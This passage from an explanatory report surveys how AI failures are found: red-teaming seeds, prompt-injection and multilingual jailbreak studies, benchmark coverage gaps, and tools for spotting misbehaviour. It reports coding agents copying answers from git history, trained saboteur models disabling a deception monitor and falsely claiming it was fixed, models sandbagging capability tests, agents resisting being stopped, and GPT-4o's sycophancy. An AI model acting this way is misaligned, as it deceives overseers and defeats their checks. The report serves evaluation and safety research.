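Mythos Preview needed no seed file, but people still set up its search. Carlini and colleagues gave it the program's source code and a short instruction to find a security vulnerability. They told each copy of the model to concentrate on a different file so that the copies wouldn't all find the same bug. Beforehand, they had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants might get a 1, and one that processes data from the internet might get a 5. The copies started with the highest-rated files, so a bug in a low-rated file would be missed if the money ran out early.

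The team chose to describe mostly memory errors, and it gives four reasons. Critical software is often written in languages that allow such errors. The most heavily audited programs have few easy bugs left, which makes them a good test of the model. Tools such as AddressSanitizer can reliably verify a memory error. The team also has long experience with this kind of bug. The last two reasons are about how easily the team can check a finding, not how much harm the bug could do. A mistake that lets one customer read another's files may cause no memory error, in which case AddressSanitizer would not report it.

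The amount of search still matters with this new starting point. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs for just under $20,000 in total. With a much smaller budget, they could easily have missed the flaw.

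Results on curl, a program and library for transferring data, were much less dramatic. Its lead developer received a report from a Mythos scan in May 2026 and described it in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms about documented behaviour and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty other bugs, with few false alarms, but no memory-safety vulnerabilities.

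That may be because curl had few serious flaws left. Its developers had fuzzed it for years, and other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. But the report also said at the top that finding anything in the most heavily used parts of the code was unlikely, and the scan found nothing there. The report lists some of those parts among the areas covered, so the model did read them, but a reader who expects to find nothing may read less carefully. The scan also used curl's list of past vulnerabilities to look for variants, which is a sensible way to find more bugs of the same kinds.

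The lead developer had not seen any AI tool report a new kind of vulnerability by then, only new instances of known kinds. The FFmpeg flaw is also of a known kind, since programmers have long known that a number too large for the space allotted to it can cause errors. More reports of suspected problems in curl arrived while the developer was drafting the article, so the scan had probably not found everything. But a single scan of one unusually well-tested program is little evidence of what later models could find or what hundreds of runs would have found.

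### Starting from Wikipedia

*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares two starting points for finding failures in language models. Its own method, SEA, looks for facts that a model gets wrong, starting from a knowledge base of 28.8 million passages from English Wikipedia. The other method, Automated Capability Discovery, has a model invent the tests from its own knowledge.

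Like a guided fuzzer, SEA uses each failure to choose what to test next. It first takes 40 passages from 13 broad subject areas and has GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about each one. If the tested model gets more than half of a passage's questions wrong, SEA counts the passage as an error, retrieves other passages with similar meanings, and tests a selection of them in the next round. It stops searching from a passage if the passages retrieved from it produce few mistakes.

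With the same budget, SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery. That figure is the average of the ratios for seven models, which range from about 16 to 82. Across all seven, SEA found 1,779 errors and Automated Capability Discovery found 56, a ratio of about 32. The ratios vary so much partly because Automated Capability Discovery found only three errors in one model and five in another.

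Even the lower figure overstates how much the starting set matters, because the two methods count different things. SEA counts Wikipedia passages that the model mostly gets wrong, while Automated Capability Discovery counts failed tasks. The latter was designed to find surprising skills and failures of many kinds, not to collect factual mistakes. The comparison also doesn't isolate the starting set, because SEA differs in having both an outside source of facts and a search that follows earlier errors.

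When Song and colleagues picked passages at random instead of following earlier errors, the overall error rate barely rose as the search continued, so following earlier errors clearly helped. On the same number of questions, models got 38% wrong with SEA and 30% with AutoBencher, another method that draws on Wikipedia, a relative difference of 26.7%. SEA's advantage was thus much smaller when both methods had an outside source. Much of the original gap probably came from SEA's access to Wikipedia and from the different ways of counting, though these experiments don't show how much came from each.

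Wikipedia also limits what SEA can find. SEA can reveal that a model gets a date from an obscure biography wrong, but it would not discover that the model flatters its users. Automated Capability Discovery could at least propose a test for flattery. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the first set of passages affects the results, but report that SEA worked well starting from several different sets.

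### Changing only the start

Cleaner experiments hold the search method fixed and change only its starting point. The red-teaming simulations by Feffer and colleagues come close to this by varying the instructions. Because the attacking model's first attempts had mostly failed, it used an established method to refine each one in response to the target's replies. The wording of the instructions still affected the results after this refinement.

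Feffer and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a much stronger attacking model. It succeeded more often overall, but the main effects of the starting instructions remained. In the original experiment, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instruction included worked examples and 14.4% when it did not. These effects were modest, and the measured properties of the instructions explained only about 6% of the variation in outcomes. Since all the instructions came from five original templates, some other feature of the templates with examples may also have caused part of the difference in success rates.

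A search can also have a high success rate while covering few techniques. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tested whether AI agents obey instructions planted in the text they read. Refining a strong seed took fewer attempts to succeed than working through a taxonomy of techniques, but it covered far fewer techniques. A weak seed did worse on both measures. A strong seed therefore suits an evaluator who wants to show that a system can fail, while a taxonomy is a better starting point for finding the different ways it can fail, though any technique missing from the taxonomy would still not be counted.

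Some developers try to remove seeds altogether. *AutoRed* (2025) argues that methods which rewrite existing prompts cover too little because they depend on those prompts. It has a model write new prompts from the point of view of different personas, drawn from a large body of text. This avoids relying on a fixed list of harmful requests, but someone still has to choose the personas, and the selection may leave out people who would think of an unusual attack.

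The evidence on language models is much thinner than the evidence on fuzzing. None of these experiments shows what happens if the same search runs for far longer from each start, so they can't settle whether a poor start delays discoveries or prevents them. Better records of how each test was produced would help. *CART* labels each test by whether it replays a stored case, adapts or expands one, or comes only from the taxonomy, the attack strategy and the results so far. An evaluator could use these labels to count how many failures came from known cases and how many from new exploration. However, a "self-generated" test can still closely resemble an old one, because the labels describe only how the system produced the test.

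## Where do the untested regions lie, and do outside evaluators reach them?

Nobody can list the failures that no one has thought of, but researchers can count what published tests cover and look at what is left over. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, did this for 210 safety benchmarks. They sorted each one by whether people are aware of the risk it tests for and whether they understand that risk from evidence:

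| What the benchmark looks for | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risks defined in advance, with fixed triggers | 170 | A fixed set of prompts known to get past safeguards |
| New instances of a risk people already understand | 33 | GPTFuzz, which searches for new prompts of that kind |
| Failures known in machine learning but neglected in safety testing | 5 | Mistakes on data unlike the training data |
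| Failures nobody foresaw | 2 | LLMArena, in which several models interact |

The last group is small partly by definition. When researchers discover an unforeseen failure, they often publish a test for it, and it becomes a known risk. A benchmark for flattery written after the 2025 update to GPT-4o would belong in the first group. Many open-ended red-teaming exercises and audits never become benchmarks, so they are missing from the survey. Yu and colleagues describe their hand-sorted counts as indicative rather than exact, but sorting errors are unlikely to explain a ratio of 170 to 2.

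The format of the tests leaves gaps too. In 143 of the benchmarks, the model gets one isolated message, so these benchmarks can't find a failure that takes several exchanges. The first group contains only 170 benchmarks, but 186 use a fixed set of data, so at least 16 of the 40 in the other groups must also use one, even though those groups are supposed to look beyond the familiar. Only 72 benchmarks explicitly state the limits of their coverage. A developer who reads a good score on one of the others could easily mistake it for a general verdict on safety.

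### Six popular benchmarks and the EU's list

The European Union has published a Code of Practice to help developers of the most capable models comply with its AI Act. It names 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that could contribute to large-scale harm. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked six widely used benchmarks to see how many of these they cover. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label all 194,955 questions, after confirming that its labels agreed well with those of experts on a sample of 597.

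No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. None tested whether AI systems collude or come into conflict with each other. Five questions tested autonomy, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 concerned cyberattacks. More than 100,000 counted as tests of *hallucination*, in which a model presents false information as fact. Most of these were ordinary exam questions, which counted because a wrong answer is a false statement.

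The zeros are less alarming given the choice of benchmarks. Five of the six test general knowledge, reasoning or truthfulness, and the sixth tests social bias, so the lack of questions on self-replication is unsurprising. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and the SecureBio biosecurity tests, even though their table lists OpenAI and Anthropic as users of the SecureBio tests. They acknowledge that companies also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations. OpenAI, for one, tracks biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. The survey therefore shows a gap in the general benchmarks that developers most often publish, but it doesn't show that these capabilities go untested. The gap still matters to a regulator who has to rely on public evidence.

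### Forty benchmarks for agents

At least three of the five categories that Prandi and colleagues found empty do have dedicated public tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, with a list of ten risks. Six of the benchmarks focus on autonomy and control. One of them, RepliBench, has 86 tasks that measure whether a model could copy itself to other computers, and another tests whether an agent can secretly carry out sabotage while supervised. Nine more focus on groups of agents, and several of those test collusion.

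The least covered category was robustness, which includes whether an agent stays safe when someone describes the same situation in different words, and whether an early mistake leads to worse ones. Seven benchmarks touch on robustness, but none has it as a main aim.

A benchmark can be designed to test for a risk and still give it little chance to occur. Li and colleagues found that 34 of the 40 benchmarks run in simplified, isolated environments and 26 give the agent only a fixed, limited set of tools. Only one lets agents use live systems. In AISI's exercise in July 2026, agents could act against real people because they had internet access. That failure would be far less likely to appear in a sealed environment with a few imitation tools.

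One of the researchers first judged which risks each benchmark covers, and three language models then looked for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the judgements. Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates how reliable the judgements are, because the models saw them before giving their own.

They also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks to see whether a model that is safe on one is safe on the others. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical), was 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, so there was no sign of agreement. Four benchmarks are not many, and Sheahan and Carroll found almost perfect agreement between two much broader measures. But a developer can't safely assume that good results on harmful requests carry over to, say, malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

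### The same requests in other languages

Counting benchmarks shows where evaluators have seldom looked, but not whether models fail there. We have some direct evidence for languages other than English. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad machine-translated 100 harmful requests from HarmBench into five languages and sent every version to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Another small Meta model, from the Llama Guard family, judged the replies. The experiment takes about two hours on a laptop.

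Gaikwad dropped 25 requests about copyrighted text, which left 50 standard requests and 25 "contextual" ones, which come with background material. The table shows the number of unsafe replies:

| Language | Standard (of 50) | Contextual (of 25) | Total (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

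Across the five translations, 35 of 375 replies were unsafe, or 9.3%. Gaikwad calculated a probability of 0.0013 that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. That calculation treats the 375 replies as independent, but they come from the same 75 requests. A borderline request may well fail in several languages, so all 35 failures could come from as few as ten requests.

A paired comparison avoids this problem. Take Swahili alone and look only at requests where the Swahili and English results differ. If language made no difference, either version would be equally likely to be the unsafe one. There were eight such requests, and the Swahili reply was the unsafe one every time. The probability of that is

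(1/2)^8 = 1/256, or about 0.4%

For Tagalog, with five such requests, the probability is 1/32, or about 3%. The difference therefore probably isn't luck, but the evidence is weaker than Gaikwad's figure suggests.

The gap between English and other languages could still come from the judge. A judge that wrongly flags a tenth of non-English text would produce much the same table, and nobody who speaks Yoruba, for example, checked the Yoruba replies. Gaikwad partly checked the translations, but not the judge, by keeping only requests that two translation systems translated similarly. No language's rate moved by more than 2.4 percentage points.

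The count of zero failures for English also leaves out the copyright requests, which would probably have added some. Gaikwad had a fair reason to exclude them. The model will reproduce English song lyrics but can't write fluent Yoruba ones, so comparing the two languages on these requests would have measured skill instead of safety.

### What the 195% figure combines

The 195% rise in successful attacks that *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* reported for its tool, MM-ART, comes from comparing two opposite corners of this table, which gives the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply, averaged over four models:

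| Language | After one exchange | After five exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| English | 21% | 36% |
| Japanese | 34% | 62% |

The rise from 21% to 62%, an increase of 195%, combines the effects of a longer conversation and a switch from English to Japanese. Lengthening the conversation in English raises the rate of unsafe replies by 71%. Switching only the language to Japanese raises it by 62% after one exchange and by 72% after five. Japanese was the worst of the six non-English languages, and some of the others made much less difference. On the first reply, Spanish, French and German had about the same rates as English.

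MM-ART checked two of the problems that affect Gaikwad's experiment. It compared machine translations of the opening messages with human ones, and the success rates differed by less than five percentage points. It also tried a second judge, Llama Guard 3, which found only a fifth to a quarter as many unsafe replies as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. A manual review suggested that Llama Guard 3 missed many. With both judges, the rates of unsafe replies were higher for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese than for languages in the Latin alphabet. Gaikwad's judge is also from the Llama Guard family, so its counts may be too low in every language, including English.

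Together, the two experiments make it likely that English tests miss failures that appear when the same requests are made in other languages. The experiments found those failures with a translation program, without outside evaluators. But both started from existing lists of harms, so neither could find a harm that only speakers of Yoruba or Japanese would recognise.

### Red-teamers who belong to the group under attack

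Several projects bring in people from outside the developer's usual circle but give them different parts of the work. In the Google DeepMind study by Weidinger and colleagues, outsiders had little say in the starting point. A program generated each instruction by randomly combining up to five settings: the rule to break, how aggressive to be, the kind of use to imitate, a topic, and sometimes a demographic group to target. The red-teamers chose only the topic. The 225 participants produced 8,360 conversations in about 1,600 hours.

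Attackers who belonged to the demographic group they were targeting got the model to break the rule they were aiming at in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for other attackers. They got it to break at least one rule in 41% of conversations, compared with 35% for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The second pair is still relevant to finding unexpected failures. If both pairs describe the same conversations, about 15% of the matched attackers' conversations broke only a rule the attacker wasn't aiming at, compared with 6% for the others. Weidinger and colleagues did not test this difference. The attackers themselves also recorded breaches of other rules, so the matched attackers may have noticed more of these breaches rather than caused more.

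That explanation would fit the later ratings of the conversations, where matching did make a difference, at least for hate speech. Raters from the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Other raters were more likely to object when the model didn't challenge a user's offensive remark.

Testing random combinations revealed that the model was more likely to stereotype women of colour than white men, although it treated no race or gender as a whole significantly worse than another. An evaluator who tested race and gender separately would have missed this. The finding was due to the design of the instructions, though, since a developer's own staff could have followed them.

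All participants lived in the United States and worked in English. The team could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as it wanted, and it did not assign attacks based on religion, age or disability. The method would work elsewhere with changes such as replacing "race" with "caste", as Weidinger and colleagues suggest, but someone has to know that caste matters before they can add it.

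### Questions from 155 African experts

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, let outsiders supply the seeds. Their benchmark tests *guardian models*, which are filters that check a chatbot's replies before a user sees them. They built it in four steps:

1. For an earlier Google project, 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda wrote 8,091 questions designed to expose harmful answers. They included health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. Abdullahi and colleagues used some of the questions written in English.
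2. GPT-5 read each question and wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond.
3. Two other models wrote a pair of conversations for each question, one that follows the rules and one that breaks them.
4. Google Translate turned the rules and conversations into African languages. The team discarded poor translations and kept ten languages.

One question describes a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks of smoking. A developer in California might never have thought to test for that belief.

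The filter has to tell the two kinds of conversation apart. Abdullahi and colleagues scored 15 models with F1, which combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, from 0 to 100. DeepSeek-3.1, the best model on the fully translated tests, scored 80.6 on them, down from 98.4 in English. Llama Guard 3 fell from 50.2 to 37.6, and another filter, NeMoGuard, fell from 36.9 to 1.4.

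They conclude that English tests overestimate how safe these systems are in other languages. Their results support this but provide much less evidence about local knowledge. All seven general-purpose models scored above 94 in English on conversations built from the same African questions. Those scores should have been lower if the local subject matter had been the difficulty, so the drop outside English must come mostly from the languages and the translations.

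The high English scores don't prove that the models understand local harms either, because the test supplies the rules. A model can flag a reply that breaks a written rule about smoking without any information about what young Nigerians believe. Llama Guard 3 and NeMoGuard apply their own fixed rules, and both did badly even in English. Perhaps those rules don't cover the local harms, but the two models might do just as badly on unfamiliar rules from Norway, and the benchmark has no such rules for comparison.

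Most of the process after the first step relied on models made in the United States and China. African experts chose the subjects, but GPT-5's output set the standard for a good answer to their questions, and so for what counted as a failure. People checked only a small part of the result, with four native speakers each reviewing 20 translated examples, in Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa. The benchmark leaves out Tumbuka, for which the team had prepared 261 test items, because the machine translations were so poor. That weakness in existing language technology is also a reason to expect failures in Tumbuka.

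Africa has more than 2,000 languages, so ten is a small start. Others have continued the work. *AfriGuard* (2026), for example, covers safety and refusals in African languages.

### A thousand contest prompts become 27,650

Experts' time is expensive, so some researchers collect a few human examples and have models generate more like them. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) did this for text-to-image models. Its human examples came from Adversarial Nibbler, an international public contest to find harmless-looking prompts that produce harmful images. One entry, "Friday Prayers", produced only pictures of Muslims, although other faiths also hold Friday services.

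Quaye and colleagues chose 1,000 entries, split equally among bias, hate, sexual content and violence. From the contestants' notes they identified seven strategies, such as using a word with two meanings or changing the place a prompt mentions. Four language models then rewrote each entry using each strategy, and a program kept the four most varied results per strategy for each entry. This produced 27,650 new prompts, 28 for nearly every original.

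The number of places named in the prompts rose from 58 to 535. Quaye and colleagues present this as a large gain in diversity, but there were nearly 28 times as many prompts, and one strategy for expanding the set was to change the place. The original prompts named a new place about once every 17 prompts, and the expanded set about once every 52. But a diversity score that also accounts for how evenly the names are spread rose from the equivalent of about 39 equally common names to about 179.

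The places don't seem to have come from the human seeds. When the language models received the strategies but no seeds, they wrote 1,050 prompts that named 130 places, more than twice as many as the 1,000 human prompts named. MM-ART's developers also measured how much opening messages differed from one another in meaning, and by their measure those written by people varied more than those written by machines. People therefore seem better at thinking of different things to ask, even though models are good at covering more countries.

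Quaye and colleagues used three automatic classifiers to judge the images. By two of them, the expanded prompts succeeded less often than the originals:

| Classifier | Original prompts | Expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet (nudity) | 41% | 31% |
| Q16 (inappropriate content in general) | 18% | 12% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter (sexual content) | 15% | 36% |

With so many more prompts, the expanded set still produced many more flagged images, but it is unclear whether these included new kinds of failure. Two of the three classifiers check for nudity or sexual content, while adding a country to a prompt mainly brings out stereotypes. On the prompts that came from bias entries, the sexual-content filter flagged 41% of the images and the general classifier only 6%. The contestants who wrote the original prompts could see that a picture was prejudiced, but no person judged the new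 images, so a stereotype about one of the added places could easily have gone unrecorded.

Quaye and colleagues warn that if the seeds lack variety, expanding them may repeat or amplify their biases instead of finding anything new. The language models that write the variations were also trained mostly on English text, so a place that no contestant came from may appear in the prompts only as foreigners imagine it.

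### Bug bounties and public contests

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report faults. Participants choose their own starting points. Each accepted report contains the input that caused the fault, so the developer can easily turn it into a test for every later model. But the developer also decides which faults qualify and how much to pay for each, so the price list works as a threat taxonomy. Few people will look for a fault that isn't on the list, such as flattery.

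Payment can also narrow the search. Weidinger and colleagues point out that people given open-ended instructions tend to look for familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and that rewarding easily identified harms encourages this. One remedy they cite is paying more for discoveries with greater impact. Yu and colleagues recommend permanent channels where anyone can submit a failure, have it checked and receive credit when it enters a benchmark.

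Public contests work in a similar way, and Weidinger and colleagues' comparison of red-teaming campaigns includes one. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, members of the public spent three days testing eight models. Of 3,883 sampled conversations, 359 were mainly about mathematics. The sample from Anthropic's campaign had seven such conversations and DeepMind's had one, although ordinary users had flagged 70. So the contest tested a subject that users complained about and that both companies' campaigns had barely covered, perhaps because the contest's rules rewarded participants for finding mathematical errors.

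The same contestants had only 16 conversations about advice and recommendations, the subject users complain about most. Hackers at a conference are outsiders to the company but probably not typical of its customers. A bounty has the same weakness because it attracts people who enjoy breaking software and have time to do it. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may never realise there is a fault to report.

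### Incident databases

People harmed by AI systems, or journalists who report on the harm, can give evaluators starting points for tests without intending to test anything. An incident database collects reports of real-world AI failures. To turn an entry into a test, an evaluator works out what the system did, recreates the situation, and decides whether the incident belongs to a listed category or needs a new one.

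An AI agent can keep only a limited amount of text in view, so when it reaches that limit, its software summarises the earlier part of the session. Li and colleagues cite real cases in which the summary dropped a safety instruction, such as one to ask before acting. The agents then took destructive actions, ignored their users' limits and resisted attempts to stop them, although no attacker was involved. Seven of the 40 agent benchmarks focus on memory. All seven test deliberate attacks on it, and none tests whether safety instructions survive a routine summary.

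Gaikwad notes that these databases record too few harms to people who are marginalised or live in remote places, because they draw mostly on English-language news. Suppose a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice equally often in English and in Hausa, but one English case in 100 reaches a database and only one Hausa case in 1,000 does. An evaluator who waits for five reports before adding a category would add one for the English failure after about 500 cases and one for the Hausa failure after about 5,000.

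Gaikwad argues that processing incidents faster would not correct this, because the developer would only be quicker to fix the kinds of harm that already get reported. That is a little too pessimistic. If both languages share a fault, the English reports may lead to a fix that also helps Hausa speakers, though they would not help with harms that occur only in Hausa.

### Different people or just more tests?

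Projects that bring in outside evaluators nearly always run more tests as well, and more tests tend to find more failures whoever runs them. Suppose a developer's team runs 1,000 tests and finds 40 kinds of failure, then outsiders run another 1,000 and find 30 kinds, 20 of them new. Had the developer's team run the second 1,000 itself, it might have found 15 new kinds, in which case the outsiders' different background would account for only about five of the 20. Measuring this difference requires the team and the outsiders to each run a second batch, with the same number of tests and the same judges.

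None of these projects has made that comparison. Gaikwad's experiment and MM-ART changed the language but not the people who chose the harms. Abdullahi and colleagues have no matching set of questions from people outside Africa. Quaye and colleagues compared 1,000 human prompts with about as many written by models, but none of the prompts came from a developer's own testers. The DEF CON contest differed from the companies' campaigns in models, rules and date as well as participants.

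Weidinger and colleagues' study comes closest to a fair comparison, because attackers inside and outside each targeted group received the same kinds of instruction. Attackers who belonged to the targeted group had no clear advantage, but the instructions had already told everyone which rule and which group to attack. Attackers chose their own topics, though they could ask for suggestions, so an easy first test would be to check whether those from the targeted group chose topics that nobody else did.

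## Do judges recognise failures they were not told to expect?

Even when a test triggers a failure, the judge may take it for normal behaviour. This happened with SWE-bench, a benchmark in which coding agents fix real bugs from public software projects. The projects' developers had already fixed these bugs, and in some versions of the benchmark the agent's copy of the project still contained their later changes. Some agents ran "git log", which lists a project's past changes, found the official fix and copied it.

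In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed one such command to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step". When they described the exploit and asked again, the model flagged the command immediately.

This is one command from one run. The first answer was understandable, since programmers often use git log, and it was cheating here only because the history contained the answer. The judge seems to have lacked a fact about the test rather than the ability to recognise cheating. In terms of p = t × r, one sentence of explanation raised *r* from about zero to about one for this command.

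Once someone has named a failure, a model can search many runs for it. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how the coding company Cursor had a model check 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, for answers that the agent had looked up. It found them in 63% of the successful runs. The agent mostly copied fixes from the public web, but in 9% of all runs it searched the project's history. When Cursor removed the history and blocked most internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the agent had needed every answer it looked up, the score would have fallen by about 55 points instead of 14, so it could probably have fixed most of those bugs unaided.

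Once evaluators have named a failure, they can also search old records for it. After the July 2026 cyber test, AISI reviewed every run and counted 19 unsanctioned actions. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Comparing what different groups do

Hodoscope, the tool that Zhong and colleagues presented in April 2026, is meant for the stage before anyone has named the failure. It doesn't decide whether an action is wrong. It compares groups of runs, such as different models on the same benchmark, and directs a human reviewer to whatever one group does much more often than the others. It works in five steps:

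1. *Split.* Divide each run into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file.
2. *Summarise.* Have a language model describe each action in about ten words and its likely purpose in another ten, leaving out the names of files and projects. Reading part of a file should then get almost the same summary in any project.
3. *Embed.* Turn each summary into an embedding of 3,072 numbers, and flatten the embeddings into a two-dimensional map.
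4. *Compare.* Estimate how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, and subtract the average density of the other groups.
5. *Review.* Colour the map red wherever a group has more than its share of actions. A person clicks on points in the red areas, reads the original actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

With K groups, the density difference for group *g* at a point *p* on the map is

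Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) - (sum of f_j(p) over every other group j) / (K - 1)

where f_g(p) is the estimated density of group *g*'s actions at that point. Suppose three models have densities of 0.09, 0.02 and 0.04 at some point. The difference for the first model is 0.09 - 0.03 = 0.06, so the area turns red on its map. If all three had a density of 0.09, the difference would be zero, however bad the behaviour was.

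Hodoscope can also rank the actions, for reviewers who would rather read a list than explore a map. It ranks an action higher if it has a large density difference and is far from those already picked, so the first few don't all show the same thing.

### A flaw in Commit0

Commit0 is a benchmark that removes most of the code from a real software library and has an agent write it again. Zhong and colleagues ran Hodoscope on the runs of 15 models and noticed a cluster of git-history commands distinctive of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, which made up 163 of its 940 actions. The model was copying the original code, which was still in each library's history.

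In this case nobody had reported the flaw before. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, gives the results for five models before and after the history was cut off:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Running time before | Running time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
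| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

The scores are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests a set of 16 tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 would then have gone from eight solved tasks to three, and each of the others would have lost two. The drop for MiniMax-M2.5 is convincing, especially as the model also took almost four times as long. A loss of two tasks could be partly luck, and DeepSeek's model got faster, whereas losing a shortcut would probably have slowed it down.

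Hodoscope had no description of this exploit, but the people reading its map probably knew of something very similar. A user had reported the git-history loophole in SWE-bench in September 2025, and Zhong and colleagues cite that report. In another trial, they used Hodoscope to identify how GPT-5 cheats on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that no agent can pass honestly. Two of the three researchers had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they already knew what the cheating looked like. The trials are good evidence that Hodoscope can bring a failure to a reviewer's attention, but weaker evidence that a reviewer who had never heard of the exploit would recognise it.

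Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first clear case of cheating:

| Benchmark | Share of actions that are clear cheating | Actions read in random order | Actions read in Hodoscope's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 6 | 1 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 29 | 3 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 91 | 4 |

The saving ranges from a factor of 6 to 23. A fixed rule decided which actions counted as cheating (any edit to a test file, for example), so the figures assume that the reviewer recognises the first clear case on sight. They also assume that the reviewer is already looking at the group that cheats. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. Without that comparison, a reviewer who started with the densest parts of the map would have read 62 actions on ImpossibleBench, but still only one on Commit0 and four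 on SWE-bench.

Hodoscope also assumes that misbehaviour is unevenly spread across the groups. If all 15 models had copied from the history as often as MiniMax-M2.5 did, the cluster would not have stood out on any model's map. So an evaluator needs at least one group that mostly behaves well, and a developer whose models all learned the same fault from the same training data may not have one. A failure that occurs in only one or two runs may not form a visible cluster.

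The summaries probably hide some failures too, because they leave out the contents of files and results. An agent that records a false figure could end up at the same point on the map as one that records the right figure.

### Three saboteurs and two harmless models

The audit by Treutlein and colleagues is a better test of recognition because the human auditor didn't know which models were faulty. To create the three saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage tasks from Anthropic's internal use, then removed the instruction and trained on the resulting transcripts. One saboteur was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic.

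The saboteurs were *overt*, meaning that nobody had trained them to hide from an audit. One received an urgent request to repair a program that monitored AI systems for deception but kept running out of memory. It made the functions that load the warning signs return empty lists, then reported that the program was fixed.

The auditor, Samuel Bowman, has a similar role in Anthropic's real pre-release audits. Petri had produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 seeds, and Bowman had two hours. All five of his verdicts were correct. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless models.

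The automated audit had missed two of the saboteurs because the evidence got lost when it combined the transcripts into averages and a summary. Its scores for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. Suppose 20 transcripts out of 2,000 score 9 out of 10 for misbehaviour when they would otherwise have scored 2. The average rises by only

20 × 7 / 2,000 = 0.07 points

That is easy to miss, particularly because even the two harmless models misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic had released. Bowman avoided this by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

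The auditor, Bowman, knew in advance what kind of fault to look for, because the task was to label each model as a saboteur or harmless. Petri also already had a score called "Unprompted Sabotage of Anthropic". The result therefore shows that an auditor looking for open sabotage can recognise it, but not that one would notice it while looking for something else.

More encouragingly, many of the incriminating transcripts had high scores for "Unprompted Bizarre Behavior", a category that does not mention sabotage. A broad category like this could pick up faults that nobody had listed, as long as someone reads the transcripts and works out what is wrong.

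Knowing the fault in advance doesn't help much if the evidence looks innocent. Jordan and Joseph describe a similar game in which some of five models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. The auditors knew to look for this, but they classified only one model correctly, or two after they were allowed to train the models further. Tossing a coin would get two or three right on average. A deliberately wrong answer can look like an honest mistake, whereas Anthropic's saboteurs left more obvious evidence by disabling safety checks and sometimes stating their goal in their private reasoning. Even good evidence may not be enough. Anthropic notes that agents in AuditBench often failed to turn accurate evidence into a correct hypothesis.

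### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented real case is the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company tested and why it released the model anyway.

OpenAI did not lack the idea of this failure. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the checks before a release. Those checks included:

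- *Offline evaluations.* These covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- *Safety evaluations.* These dealt mainly with harm by malicious users, along with answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health.
- *A/B tests.* A small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. They seemed to like it.
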